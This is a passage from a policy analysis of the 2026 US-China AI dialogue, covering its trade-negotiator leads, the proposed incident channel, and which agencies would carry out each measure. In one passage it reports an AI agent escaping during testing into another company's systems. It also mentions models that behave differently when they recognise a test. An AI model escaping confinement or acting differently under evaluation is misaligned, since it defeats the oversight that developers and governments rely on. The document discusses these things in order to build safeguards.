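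Congress could settle part of that argument. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure and court review. Members have introduced early bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. Such a law would name the agency in charge, and a new president could not revoke it on taking office. It would also leave the president less of the freedom to improvise that Trump used in June, which may be one reason the White House has not asked for it.

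## The Treasury and vice-premier channel, 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the 2026 AI Dialogue, are trade negotiators. By July 2026 they had been meeting regularly for about a year and a half, mostly on issues such as tariffs, rare earths and TikTok, according to TTNews (2026). Between May and September their governments added AI to those talks. The diplomats who had led the 2024 Geneva talks still had a role in the summits but no longer led the AI talks.

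### From the Beijing summit to the trade negotiators

Bessent's early contact on AI was Liao Min, a vice finance minister who had worked on trade talks with Washington for years. Liao could help prepare a meeting because he knew how the Treasury worked. But he ranked well below Bessent, and the finance ministry has no part in regulating AI, so Beijing would need somebody more senior to lead the talks.

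Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump was less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), announced that the presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had made no formal announcement by then. Bessent already expected to run the dialogue when the MFA announced it.

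Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments were aiming for September, with Bessent leading for the United States, but had not settled the dates, the agenda or the other participants. One source said China would spend the next month consulting internally about which ministries would send officials. China also wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

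The consultations fit what outsiders know of the Chinese system. The CAC, MIIT, the NDRC and the science ministry each had a claim to take part, and they answer to different senior leaders. It is less clear why Beijing, which wanted technical talks, put the delegation under the vice premier for trade. Perhaps it intended the officials under him to handle the technical talks. Or it may simply have chosen Bessent's existing counterpart, since Washington had named its lead first. Neither government has explained the choice.

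Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected a first meeting to produce little more than some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier AI model. Even that could matter, because American officials were considering whether to restrict companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Chinese officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's best models.

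The AI talks went ahead even though the trade relationship was going badly. On 30 July, seven weeks before the talks, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, held a call with He. Bessent pressed China to keep its promises on rare earths and farm goods, and He expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures. A source familiar with the talks told Axios that China had continued to "escalate and cause chaos" and that this would have consequences.

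### New York, 20 September

The delegations met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters, four days before Xi's talks at the White House. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) gives trade and AI roughly equal weight. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mostly describes an exchange on economic and trade issues between He, Bessent and Greer, and adds in a final sentence that they also discussed AI.

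On 24 September, He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), gave the conversation a more formal status. In remarks carried by the state broadcaster CCTV, he said He Lifeng and Bessent, as the leads for their countries, had held the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The dialogue was part of the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. He Yadong said follow-up work would continue under the same mechanism.

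This was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but diplomats had already met on AI in Geneva. It is also unclear whether the negotiators thought of it beforehand as the first session of something new. The next morning's Euronews headline, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026), described the dialogue as still to come.

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to CCTV, that time had been very short and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November.

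The published accounts of the New York talks name He, Bessent and Greer, none of whom works on testing models, though they may have brought specialists. Outsiders know less about who took part than they did about the 2024 Geneva talks, for which both governments listed the agencies that attended.

Xi told Trump at their meeting on 24 September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together against misuse of the technology, according to Xinhua. Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng also attended for China. Together they had influence over the internet regulator, the diplomats and the trade officials, a wider range of authority than He Lifeng had brought to New York.

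### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published an English version of its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI. They have three sentences each and match closely, with these differences:

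| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The first difference probably means little. Both governments refer to a "next" exchange, so both count an earlier one, most likely the New York talks. The Chinese wording could suggest that some setup work remained, but it could equally be a translator's choice. Xinhua's short bulletin *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also refers to the "next round".

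The dates differ slightly more. Both "by November" and "in November" rule out December, but only "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

The names reflect a real disagreement, though perhaps a harmless one. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House reported that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The State Council did not use it in its passage on the dialogue. Trump prefers the term as a new name for AI in general. Researchers, however, usually mean by "superintelligence" a system far more capable than people, which would exclude nearly everything that might go wrong in the next few months. An official on night duty deciding whether a runaway hacking agent was an "SI incident" could reach a different answer depending on which meaning they used. The White House plainly intends the broader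 meaning, so a one-line definition would remove the problem.

The two passages' omissions are more serious than their differences. Neither passage names a lead agency, an office that will send or receive warnings, or a type of event that requires a warning. Both governments promise only to "exchange views" in the dialogue. The 2015 cyber accord at least stated how often ministers would meet and what they would review.

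### The missing details of the incident channel

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* gives the fullest Chinese list of what the November talks should settle. The first task is to agree on how to classify and grade risks, so that both governments mean the same thing by a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is to set rules for the channel, covering which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it does not report. The list also includes wider participation by other countries. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentator with good access, so the list is a guide to Chinese thinking rather than an agreed agenda.

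The rule against failing to report would be the hardest to negotiate. In September the two governments promised to set up a communication line. A duty to use it, with a penalty for not reporting, would require each government to admit failures at its own companies on a fixed timetable. The US government would have trouble keeping such a promise because it relies largely on companies to tell it what has gone wrong.

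The two governments have also not decided whose models the channel covers. EconoTimes understood Bessent to mean that each government would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But if a gang in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to attack American hospitals, the Americans would know before the Chinese did, and would want help tracing the gang rather than a warning. The 2015 cyber hotline was for similar requests, which need police officers at each end. Bessent has since complained that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models, so Washington may well want to use the channel to ask for such help. Beijing might then come to see it as a channel for complaints.

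On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik. As of late November neither appears to have announced who would staff it. The cyber hotline took at least nine months to open, so the delay is not unusual. Bessent and He can already telephone each other, as they did in July, so the channel will add something only if it is staffed by people who can judge a technical report at any hour, and neither lead has many such people.

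### Bessent's speech and the chip curbs

Bessent gave the speech at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group that promotes contact between the two countries. The speech is the clearest public statement of what Washington wants from the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences.

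This programme was broader than the one he had described in May, which was mainly about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. Testing before release is where the Treasury depends most on other agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI.

China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Two days later, a China Daily editorial welcomed dialogue on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by advocating cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China.

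On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent did not control this decision. He had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but afterwards played them down, saying that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. He also said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

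### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that settled neither the chip dispute nor the tariff cuts under negotiation.

In an interview with NBC that day, Trump said he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". They "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, he said, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Bessent's hope of exchanging test methods is compatible with that position because an exchange imposes no requirements on American companies, but a joint rule requiring companies to test their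 models would be hard to reconcile with it.

In the official Chinese account, Xi addresses AI in one sentence. He called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version has Trump proposing closer cooperation in farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", so it uses a different term for AI for each president. The only new joint decision it records is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, which might or might not include AI.

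### What the presidents agreed about military AI

The evidence for the military understanding comes mainly from Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and he also referred to "any military decisions" and "major military actions". AsiaOne reported that the understanding included other safeguards but did not list them.

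The last and narrowest version would forbid software to start a war or a large attack without a human's approval. That approval could be as little as an officer pressing a button after a system recommended the attack, and a drone could still choose its own target once a general had ordered the operation. No government is known to plan to let software launch a major operation by itself, so both militaries could probably accept this version without changing anything.

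China has not confirmed the understanding in its account of the meeting. Xi's sentence is about AI in general and does not mention armed forces or weapons. China presents it as his own view, not as an agreement with Trump. The sentence is consistent with a rule about military decisions, but also with almost any policy short of giving up control altogether.

The Lima statement of 2024 had better support, because the White House and Xinhua published nearly identical sentences on nuclear weapons. The evidence for this understanding is an American official's recollection on television and a general remark in a Chinese summary. Trump's comments to NBC, as reported, did not mention a military agreement either. Bessent also had a reason to play up the conversation, because administration officials had said in advance that the trip would produce no announcement on tariff cuts. He presented the understanding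 as one of the trip's major achievements.

The most likely explanation is that the presidents agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge of weapons, and Bessent turned this into something closer to a rule. Xi may instead have accepted a more specific promise but kept it out of the Chinese account until his officers had worked out what it meant. China's silence is consistent with both explanations.

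The Chinese account lists Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng, Huang Kunming (the Party chief of Guangdong province) "and others" as attending. None of the four is a defence official. A PLA officer could have been among the others, but probably not one of comparable rank, because Chinese summaries normally name the most senior people. The account does not list the Americans. The two presidents had the authority to make the promise themselves, but officers in both countries will need a more exact text than Bessent gave.

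### Did the November exchange take place?

As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place or who attended.

The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as fulfilling the September promise. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, and Phoenix TV reported that superintelligence would be a main subject of the American consultations there. He Lifeng attended Xi's meeting with Trump, and Bessent also went to Shenzhen. If the two leads talked on the sidelines, that would have met both versions of the promise, and they could have done so without publishing anything.

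The other reading is that the exchange was still to come or had been delayed. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, has a caption that still describes the next dialogue as set for that month. Someone at Caixin evidently did not count Shenzhen as the exchange, although the caption may simply have been out of date.

Even if the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, the two sides cannot have done much of the work postponed from New York. The presidents had an hour, which also had to cover tariffs, soybeans and Iran, so they had no time to define a serious incident or compare test methods. Technical officials had therefore probably not yet had the detailed discussion that Beijing asked for in July. It is too early to call this a failure, because even the trade council agreed in May first met only on 13 November, by video, and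 trade is the subject these negotiators know best.

Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That subject falls within the work of the CAC in China and CAISI in the United States, so the talks would quickly show whether the leads could get those agencies to cooperate.

### The case for economic officials

Bessent and He Lifeng are well matched by Beijing's standards. American treasury secretaries have dealt with Chinese vice premiers since 2006, when Henry Paulson and Wu Yi led the first of a series of economic dialogues. The two sides did not have to argue about protocol, whereas Lloyd Austin had to do so for months before he could speak to a Chinese general. He Lifeng also ranks above the ministers who would have to cooperate, unlike Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry department head who led the Chinese side at Geneva.

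The two leads also know each other and have access to their presidents. Vice-Premier He attended Xi's meetings with Trump in both Washington and Shenzhen. A negotiator who can find out within a day what his president will accept is very useful when two governments distrust each other. The trade talks also follow a schedule, so the leads keep meeting whether or not there is progress on AI. The Geneva channel had no such schedule and never held a second session.

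The choice makes more sense than it first appears. Under the June order, the Treasury runs a clearinghouse for software flaws, and banks are obvious targets for a model that is good at hacking. Vice-Premier He has influence at the NDRC, which reportedly coordinates AI policy among Chinese ministries. If the first serious incident is an attack on the financial system, the Treasury secretary and He would be among the right people to contact.

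### The case against them

Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng can order the measures under discussion. They can only carry messages or persuade colleagues. The powers belong to the CAC, the NSA and the two militaries, and CAISI handles even the voluntary testing of American models.

But that objection would apply to almost anyone. Below the two presidents, no official in either country supervises both the testing of commercial models and the armed forces. Marco Rubio, Wang Yi or an intelligence chief would have the same problem. It matters more whether whoever leads the talks includes the responsible agencies. The public accounts of the New York talks mention none of them, which is not encouraging.

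A more specific difficulty is that the economic channel makes it easier to propose trading AI commitments for chips. AI safety and chips were already linked, since the Chinese delegation raised export controls in Geneva, where diplomats led the talks. In the economic channel, though, the vice premier can offer rare earths or farm purchases as well as promises on AI, and ask for chips in return. Some American negotiators might welcome the extra room to trade. The risk is that negotiators will grant or withhold a warning line, which both countries need for their own safety, depending on the state of the tariff talks, as Beijing has often done with military contacts.

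Bessent is also poorly placed to make such a bargain, because the Commerce Department issues the chip licences. Beijing saw from the curbs of 16 November that another department could tighten restrictions a week after the American lead had spoken warmly about cooperation. Trump had apparently settled the policy himself, so Commerce was not necessarily defying Bessent. But Vice-Premier He had less reason afterwards to think that a concession to the Treasury would get him anything from Commerce in return.

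So far the connection has done limited damage. The angry exchanges of July did not prevent the New York talks, and the new curbs did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting or stop Xi from raising AI safety there. They may have delayed the working-level exchange, but nobody has produced evidence of that. The economic officials were a sensible choice for starting a dialogue in a year when the presidents' relationship centered largely on trade. They are a weaker choice for the technical work that they put off until November, unless they delegate it.

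Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The final list of tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 make up most of their remaining business. No plan for a separate AI session there appears to have been published. MOFCOM has placed the follow-up on AI under the trade mechanism, so if the truce lapses and Beijing suspends the consultations, the AI dialogue will have no separate meetings in which to continue.

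## Which agencies would carry out each measure, and how to pair them

Other officials will have to carry out what the AI dialogue agrees, whoever leads it. Four measures were under discussion in 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Bessent named three in his speech of 10 November: a channel for alerts about serious incidents, an exchange of methods for testing models before release, and ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology. By Bessent's account, the presidents applied the third to military decisions nine days later. The fourth measure, keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, was his main aim in May.

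The table divides each measure into steps. Neither government has published which agency would carry out each step, so the entries are inferences from what each agency can do. "No owner" means at least one government has nobody with the necessary power, or has not said who would use it. "No match" means both governments have somebody, but with very different powers.

| Measure | Step | Power needed | United States | China | Match |
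|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | Learn of the incident | Make companies report | Nobody; companies may tell CAISI | CAC, for public services | No owner |
| | Judge how serious it is | Skill and access to the model | CAISI, NSA, NNSA | CNCERT/CC, state-backed institutes | Partial |
| | Decide to tell the other government | A leader's permission | The president | Xi | Only at the top |
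| | Send and receive the warning | An office open day and night | Not named | Not named | No owner |
| | Limit the damage | Power over networks and AI services | CISA, mostly by advising | CAC can suspend services; MPS can investigate | No match |
| Test methods | Decide what to share | Power to release secrets | NSA and NNSA for classified tests, Commerce for the rest | CAC for its own standards, otherwise unclear | Partial |
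| | Compare methods | Experience of testing | CAISI | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Good |
| | Adopt a method | Set tests that companies must pass | CAISI, by agreement only | TC260 writes standards, CAC enforces them | No match |
| Military decisions | Define the promise | Authority over military policy | Pentagon policy office | CMC, office not known | Partial |
| | Give the order | Command | President and defense secretary | Xi, through the CMC | Good |
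| | Write rules for operations and weapons | Control of plans and purchases | Joint Staff, commands, Pentagon buyers | CMC departments, theatre commands | Good on paper |
| | Explain the orders to the other military | Permission to disclose | Pentagon, within the 1999 law | Not named | No owner |
| Non-state groups | Decide which models are dangerous | Tests and a threshold | NSA for hacking, nobody for biology | Nobody | No owner |
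| | Protect models from theft | Order companies to improve security | Nobody directly | MPS, through network security rules | No owner |
| | Limit who can use or download them | Control of release | Commerce, through export law | CAC, for public services | No match |
| | Catch people who misuse them | Police powers | FBI, Justice Department | MPS | Good |

### How far a warning would get

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

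Suppose such an agent got into a Hangzhou hospital's computers. OpenAI would probably know before either government, and no federal AI rule would require it to tell Washington. If it did tell CAISI, engineers there or at the NSA could work out what the agent was doing, but they would need permission to warn Beijing, and nobody has said who could give it outside working hours. The most likely route today is a phone call from Bessent to He Lifeng, whose staff would then have to find someone able to alert the hospital. A warning from China to the US could fail even earlier, because a Chinese laboratory does not have to register a model it uses only internally.

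The older lines are no substitute. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Koh write that the defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They define an incident as an AI system endangering life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face escape might not meet that definition, but each government would want to hear of such near misses because they show what the newest systems can do. A channel with a high threshold for alerts therefore also needs a routine way to share information about lesser events.

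Elmgren and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, although China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They would open the channel anyway, because better reporting could take years and the risks are growing quickly. That makes sense for routine exchanges, but in an emergency, a government that has not heard of an incident cannot warn the other government, which may mistake the silence for concealment.

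### Test methods are the easiest to share

Engineers at CAISI and at the Chinese institutes do similar work, and some of their problems involve few secrets. At a Brookings discussion in October, Sheehan listed evaluating loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building "sandboxes" that really confine a model, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). An engineer can explain how to detect a model that behaves well only when tested, without revealing how well any particular model can hack.

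If Chinese officials liked an American test, TC260 could turn it into a standard and the CAC could make companies pass it. CAISI could only ask American companies to agree to a Chinese test it liked. Beijing might reasonably object to a deal in which both governments promised to use the same tests, because only Chinese companies would have to take them.

The two governments may also want different things from the exchange. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites this remark and interprets it as an ambition to set global norms. A CAC official who shares that view would treat an American test as a step towards an American rule, even if the test were technically sound.

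The choice of which risk to discuss also matters. American arrangements are strongest on hacking, which the June order covers, but Asia Society considers it especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It thinks biological and nuclear weapons might be easier to discuss, since neither government wants anyone else to learn how to make them. However, no American agency has the job of deciding which models pose a biological risk. The nuclear tests are secret, but through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, other developers are already learning the method behind the NNSA's filter for dangerous questions. If the lawyers agreed, that method might be a good first thing to show Chinese engineers.

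### Military orders

The two militaries have the staffs needed to turn a promise into orders, and Trump and Xi can tell them to do it. But the two sides have no agreed definition of the promise, and neither military has a way to learn what the other has ordered.

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua University, has suggested building on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, he would bring in Britain, France and Russia, and have China and the United States develop more detailed methods of assessing and controlling the risks. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would need to agree on red lines within those systems. For example, they might allow software to sort satellite images but forbid it from passing on a launch warning before an officer has checked it.

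That level of detail would require officers from US Strategic Command and the PLA Rocket Force, or people who could speak for them. The choice of delegates therefore matters more as the military promise becomes more useful. Diplomats negotiated the 2024 sentence without such officers, but they could hardly settle which warning systems count.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

Fudan's researchers point out that Bessent's emphasis on non-state groups moved the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a threat both governments could acknowledge. The two countries' police have also worked together before. If a gang used a model to attack banks in both countries, the FBI and the MPS could send each other the kind of requests they exchanged after 2015.

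Stopping the gang from getting the model is harder. A developer can keep a closed model on its own servers and choose its customers. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could repair their software, but it included no Chinese institutions and refused a Chinese think tank's request. Washington could exchange advice with Beijing on how to protect such models from theft, but it would have more trouble explaining why Chinese hospitals should not also use them to repair their software.

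Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards without permission, and most leading Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to work on making open models safer, but they warn Washington against using the talks to make China restrict them. They note that the Trump administration encourages American open models for strategic reasons. Each government could give an agency power over the release of open models, but neither has, largely because each wants the world to use its own country's models.

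### Sheehan's pairs

Sheehan matches subjects with Chinese bodies but doesn't name their US counterparts, because the US government had not settled its own agencies' roles when he wrote. The third column of the table below adds the closest US counterparts.

| Subject | Sheehan's choice in China | Nearest American body | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and standards | CAC, with TC260 and CNCERT/CC | CAISI | CAISI cannot compel a company |
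| Overall AI policy | NDRC | Super Intelligence Force | An intelligence chief leads it, and it has no announced part in the talks |
| Long-term course of the science | MOST | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Congress restricts its cooperation with China |
| Applications and industrial standards | MIIT | Commerce Department | None of the four measures depends mainly on it |
| Multilateral questions | MFA | State Department | Neither can regulate AI |

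Sheehan regards He Lifeng as the logical counterpart to Bessent. At the level below them, he thinks the NDRC would be a good choice to lead the Chinese delegation, because it coordinates AI policy and He Lifeng has strong ties there. If it doesn't, he expects the MFA's arms-control department to lead. He wonders whether the Finance Ministry will keep a coordinating role, since its vice-minister, Liao Min, helped set up the dialogue.

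This arrangement would work well for test methods. It puts the regulator, its standards committee and its emergency centre in one working group, under a vice premier who could persuade the NDRC or MIIT to help. It is less useful for the military promise and for crime, because neither the PLA nor the police is on Sheehan's main list. He wrote before the presidents discussed military decisions, and a delegation following his plan would now also need people from the CMC's Joint Staff Department and the MPS.

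He would also welcome more Party commissions at the talks, because they hold the real power. One of their officials could help get permission to tell Washington about a failure in China, which the ministries cannot get alone. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission set a precedent by sending someone to Geneva. However, Washington cannot insist on this, because each government chooses its own delegates.

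### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society lists five functions a government needs to manage the most advanced models: testing them, reviewing the danger to national security, weighing the effects on industry, coordinating diplomacy, and getting a decision from top leaders. No agency in either country performs all five, so Asia Society describes an expertise–authority gap. Even when both presidents want to cooperate, their officials may be unable to define a risk, agree on a threshold, or act when a model crosses it.

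Asia Society therefore concludes that the talks need layers. Technical bodies would compare tests, and diplomats and security officials would supervise them. The measures would start narrowly, with misuse of AI for hacking and biological weapons, and might later extend to loss of control over AI. Asia Society expects even this to take at least one or two years.

The table supports most of the argument, but the gap takes different forms in the two countries. CAISI has expertise but no authority, while the CAC has authority over public services and some expertise through its subordinate bodies. A meeting between them would bring together good testers and a strong regulator, which would help the two sides compare methods but do much less to help them keep a joint promise.

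Layers can also separate the people who most need to speak to each other. A tester who finds something alarming needs a quick decision from the political layer. Asia Society suggests that a new White House AI adviser could work across departments and connect industry to the talks. Trump has since given Jay Clayton a coordinating job, but not the adviser role Asia Society described. Asia Society is also watching whether China includes Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has advised the United Nations. He would bring expertise and foreign experience, but not the power to order a test.

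Xiao uses the same phrase for a different problem, which is that companies, universities and safety organisations have the knowledge while governments as a whole have the authority. If she is right, moving officials around will not close the gap, and the laboratories need a way into the talks. Asia Society agrees that the two governments need a mechanism for this. It also hopes the dialogue will push China to gather its scattered testers into a smaller body with more power. CnAISDA is a discouraging precedent. Foreign pressure produced an association without clear powers of its own, which suggests that foreigners can get Beijing to create a counterpart more easily than they can get it to empower one.

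MacCarthy and Schonander propose a smaller change, in which each government would send senior officials and technical experts together. If Beijing sends somebody as powerful as Cai Qi, Washington should send someone equally powerful as well as its engineers. They would limit the talks to technical problems such as hacking, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure, and exclude chip controls and Chinese access to American models.

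Their advice is easy to follow and suits the exchange of test methods. It would not have helped much with the other measures, because inviting better-suited people to the talks cannot give CAISI power over a company or make a laboratory report an accident. The Americans already tried to exclude chips at Geneva, and the Chinese raised them anyway. But chip controls stayed out of the New York talks in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, even though trade officials were in charge.

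### Who should run the incident channel

Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department run the American side of an AI centre, with support from CAISI. State already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles arms-control messages. That centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI centre could similarly have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. The Chinese equivalent would be the MFA working with the CAC, or the CAC in the lead if speed matters more than protocol. Because the CAC is both a state body and a Party office, they would have it take part in its state capacity.

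This is the most complete solution to the missing office in the table. It puts people who can read a technical report next to people who know how to talk to a foreign government. It is weaker on the decision to send a warning. Elmgren and Koh think the CAC could route messages to experts without first referring them to political leaders. That is plausible for a message from Washington, but much less likely for one that tells Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese laboratory, especially since the CAC's director answers to Xi's chief of staff.

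The plan also predates the Treasury's central role. Elmgren and Koh suggest placing the channel within or beside the AI dialogue if the dialogue becomes permanent, which would now put the channel close to Bessent. He would have to hand the daily work to State or build an office in the Treasury. The Treasury has some relevant staff through its clearinghouse for software flaws, but the clearinghouse does not cover biology or runaway models.

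Just before the September summit, Godek and Elmgren proposed a larger structure in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with military and civilian subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren took the format from the 1998 maritime talks, and would use the existing defence channels for military AI that acts in the physical world.

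Only this plan clearly assigns responsibility for the military measure. The review after an incident is also useful, because officials who have argued about one case will define the next one better. But a large structure has more positions to fill and more ways to stall. If the coordinating group could not meet until both militaries had chosen their delegates, a disagreement about drones might delay warnings about runaway software.

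Xiao would begin more modestly, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and a joint technical group that meets regularly. The contact points would let CAISI call CNCERT/CC directly, if both were authorised to speak, and could later become a permanent channel. She has also suggested joint or parallel exercises, which would quickly reveal any missing authorisation before a real emergency, when it would be dangerous.

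At the Brookings discussion after the September summit, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing". Officials would start with limited information about worrying incidents, including what was already public, and postpone the argument over what each government must disclose. This proposal would require the least of the agencies, because nobody has to compel a company or declassify a document to discuss a published report. It would do little in a real emergency, but the officials would at least already know each other. Chan added that even a limited official dialogue mattered because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top".

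Chinese participants have asked for more definite rules. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November included consequences for a government that failed to report, which would require an enforcer and a US law that does not exist. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would limit cooperation to serious risks, such as infrastructure attacks and AI systems that escape control, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting ordinary AI and scientific exchange. Her limits would make the agencies' work easier because they would have less to define. Yuyuan Tantian also reported that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested his state could experiment first while Washington moves slowly. California, home to several leading AI laboratories, could test reporting methods, but it could not conduct foreign policy or pass on NSA intelligence.

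### The case that leaders decide

*How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, published by Kimmel in September, includes a small survey about which AI topics the two governments could usefully discuss. Seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China gave only two of twelve topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Six people from the unofficial AI talks were more hopeful about almost everything. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or referrals, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but the former officials' experience of negotiating with Beijing explains their greater pessimism.

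Talks between the two countries have usually stopped because leaders wanted them to. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, Beijing suspended talks on law enforcement and climate change as well as the military meetings. The climate negotiators, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, were one of the best-matched pairs in the relationship. Both were special envoys, had dealt with each other for years and worked on a problem that both governments wanted to solve. Beijing suspended their talks anyway, and formal meetings resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to it in Bali. Elmgren and Koh want civilians to run the incident channel because military lines are more exposed to political shocks. That may help, but the climate talks were also run by civilians and still stopped in 2022.

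Good counterparts may also be a result of political will rather than a cause of progress. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington in 2015 because he wanted to avoid sanctions before a state visit. A leader who wants a result can usually find someone able to deliver it, and one who doesn't can send people without authority. Kimmel describes the hawks' suspicion that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue fills out a summit announcement, makes them look responsible and delays binding rules. A weak delegation suits that purpose. On this view, advising the two governments to match their agencies won't help if they don't want an agreement.

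American politics supports the same argument. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks and crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit on American developers. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s, and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). While he holds that position, even an American agency with full power over AI models could not promise Beijing compulsory tests.

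Chinese scholars also emphasise politics. Fudan's researchers call the chip trade the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Xiao thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, because experts already discuss many of these problems in unofficial meetings. She asked both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

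### What capable agencies would add

Asia Society would reply that even when leaders want cooperation, they get "a channel rather than a process" unless their agencies can follow through.

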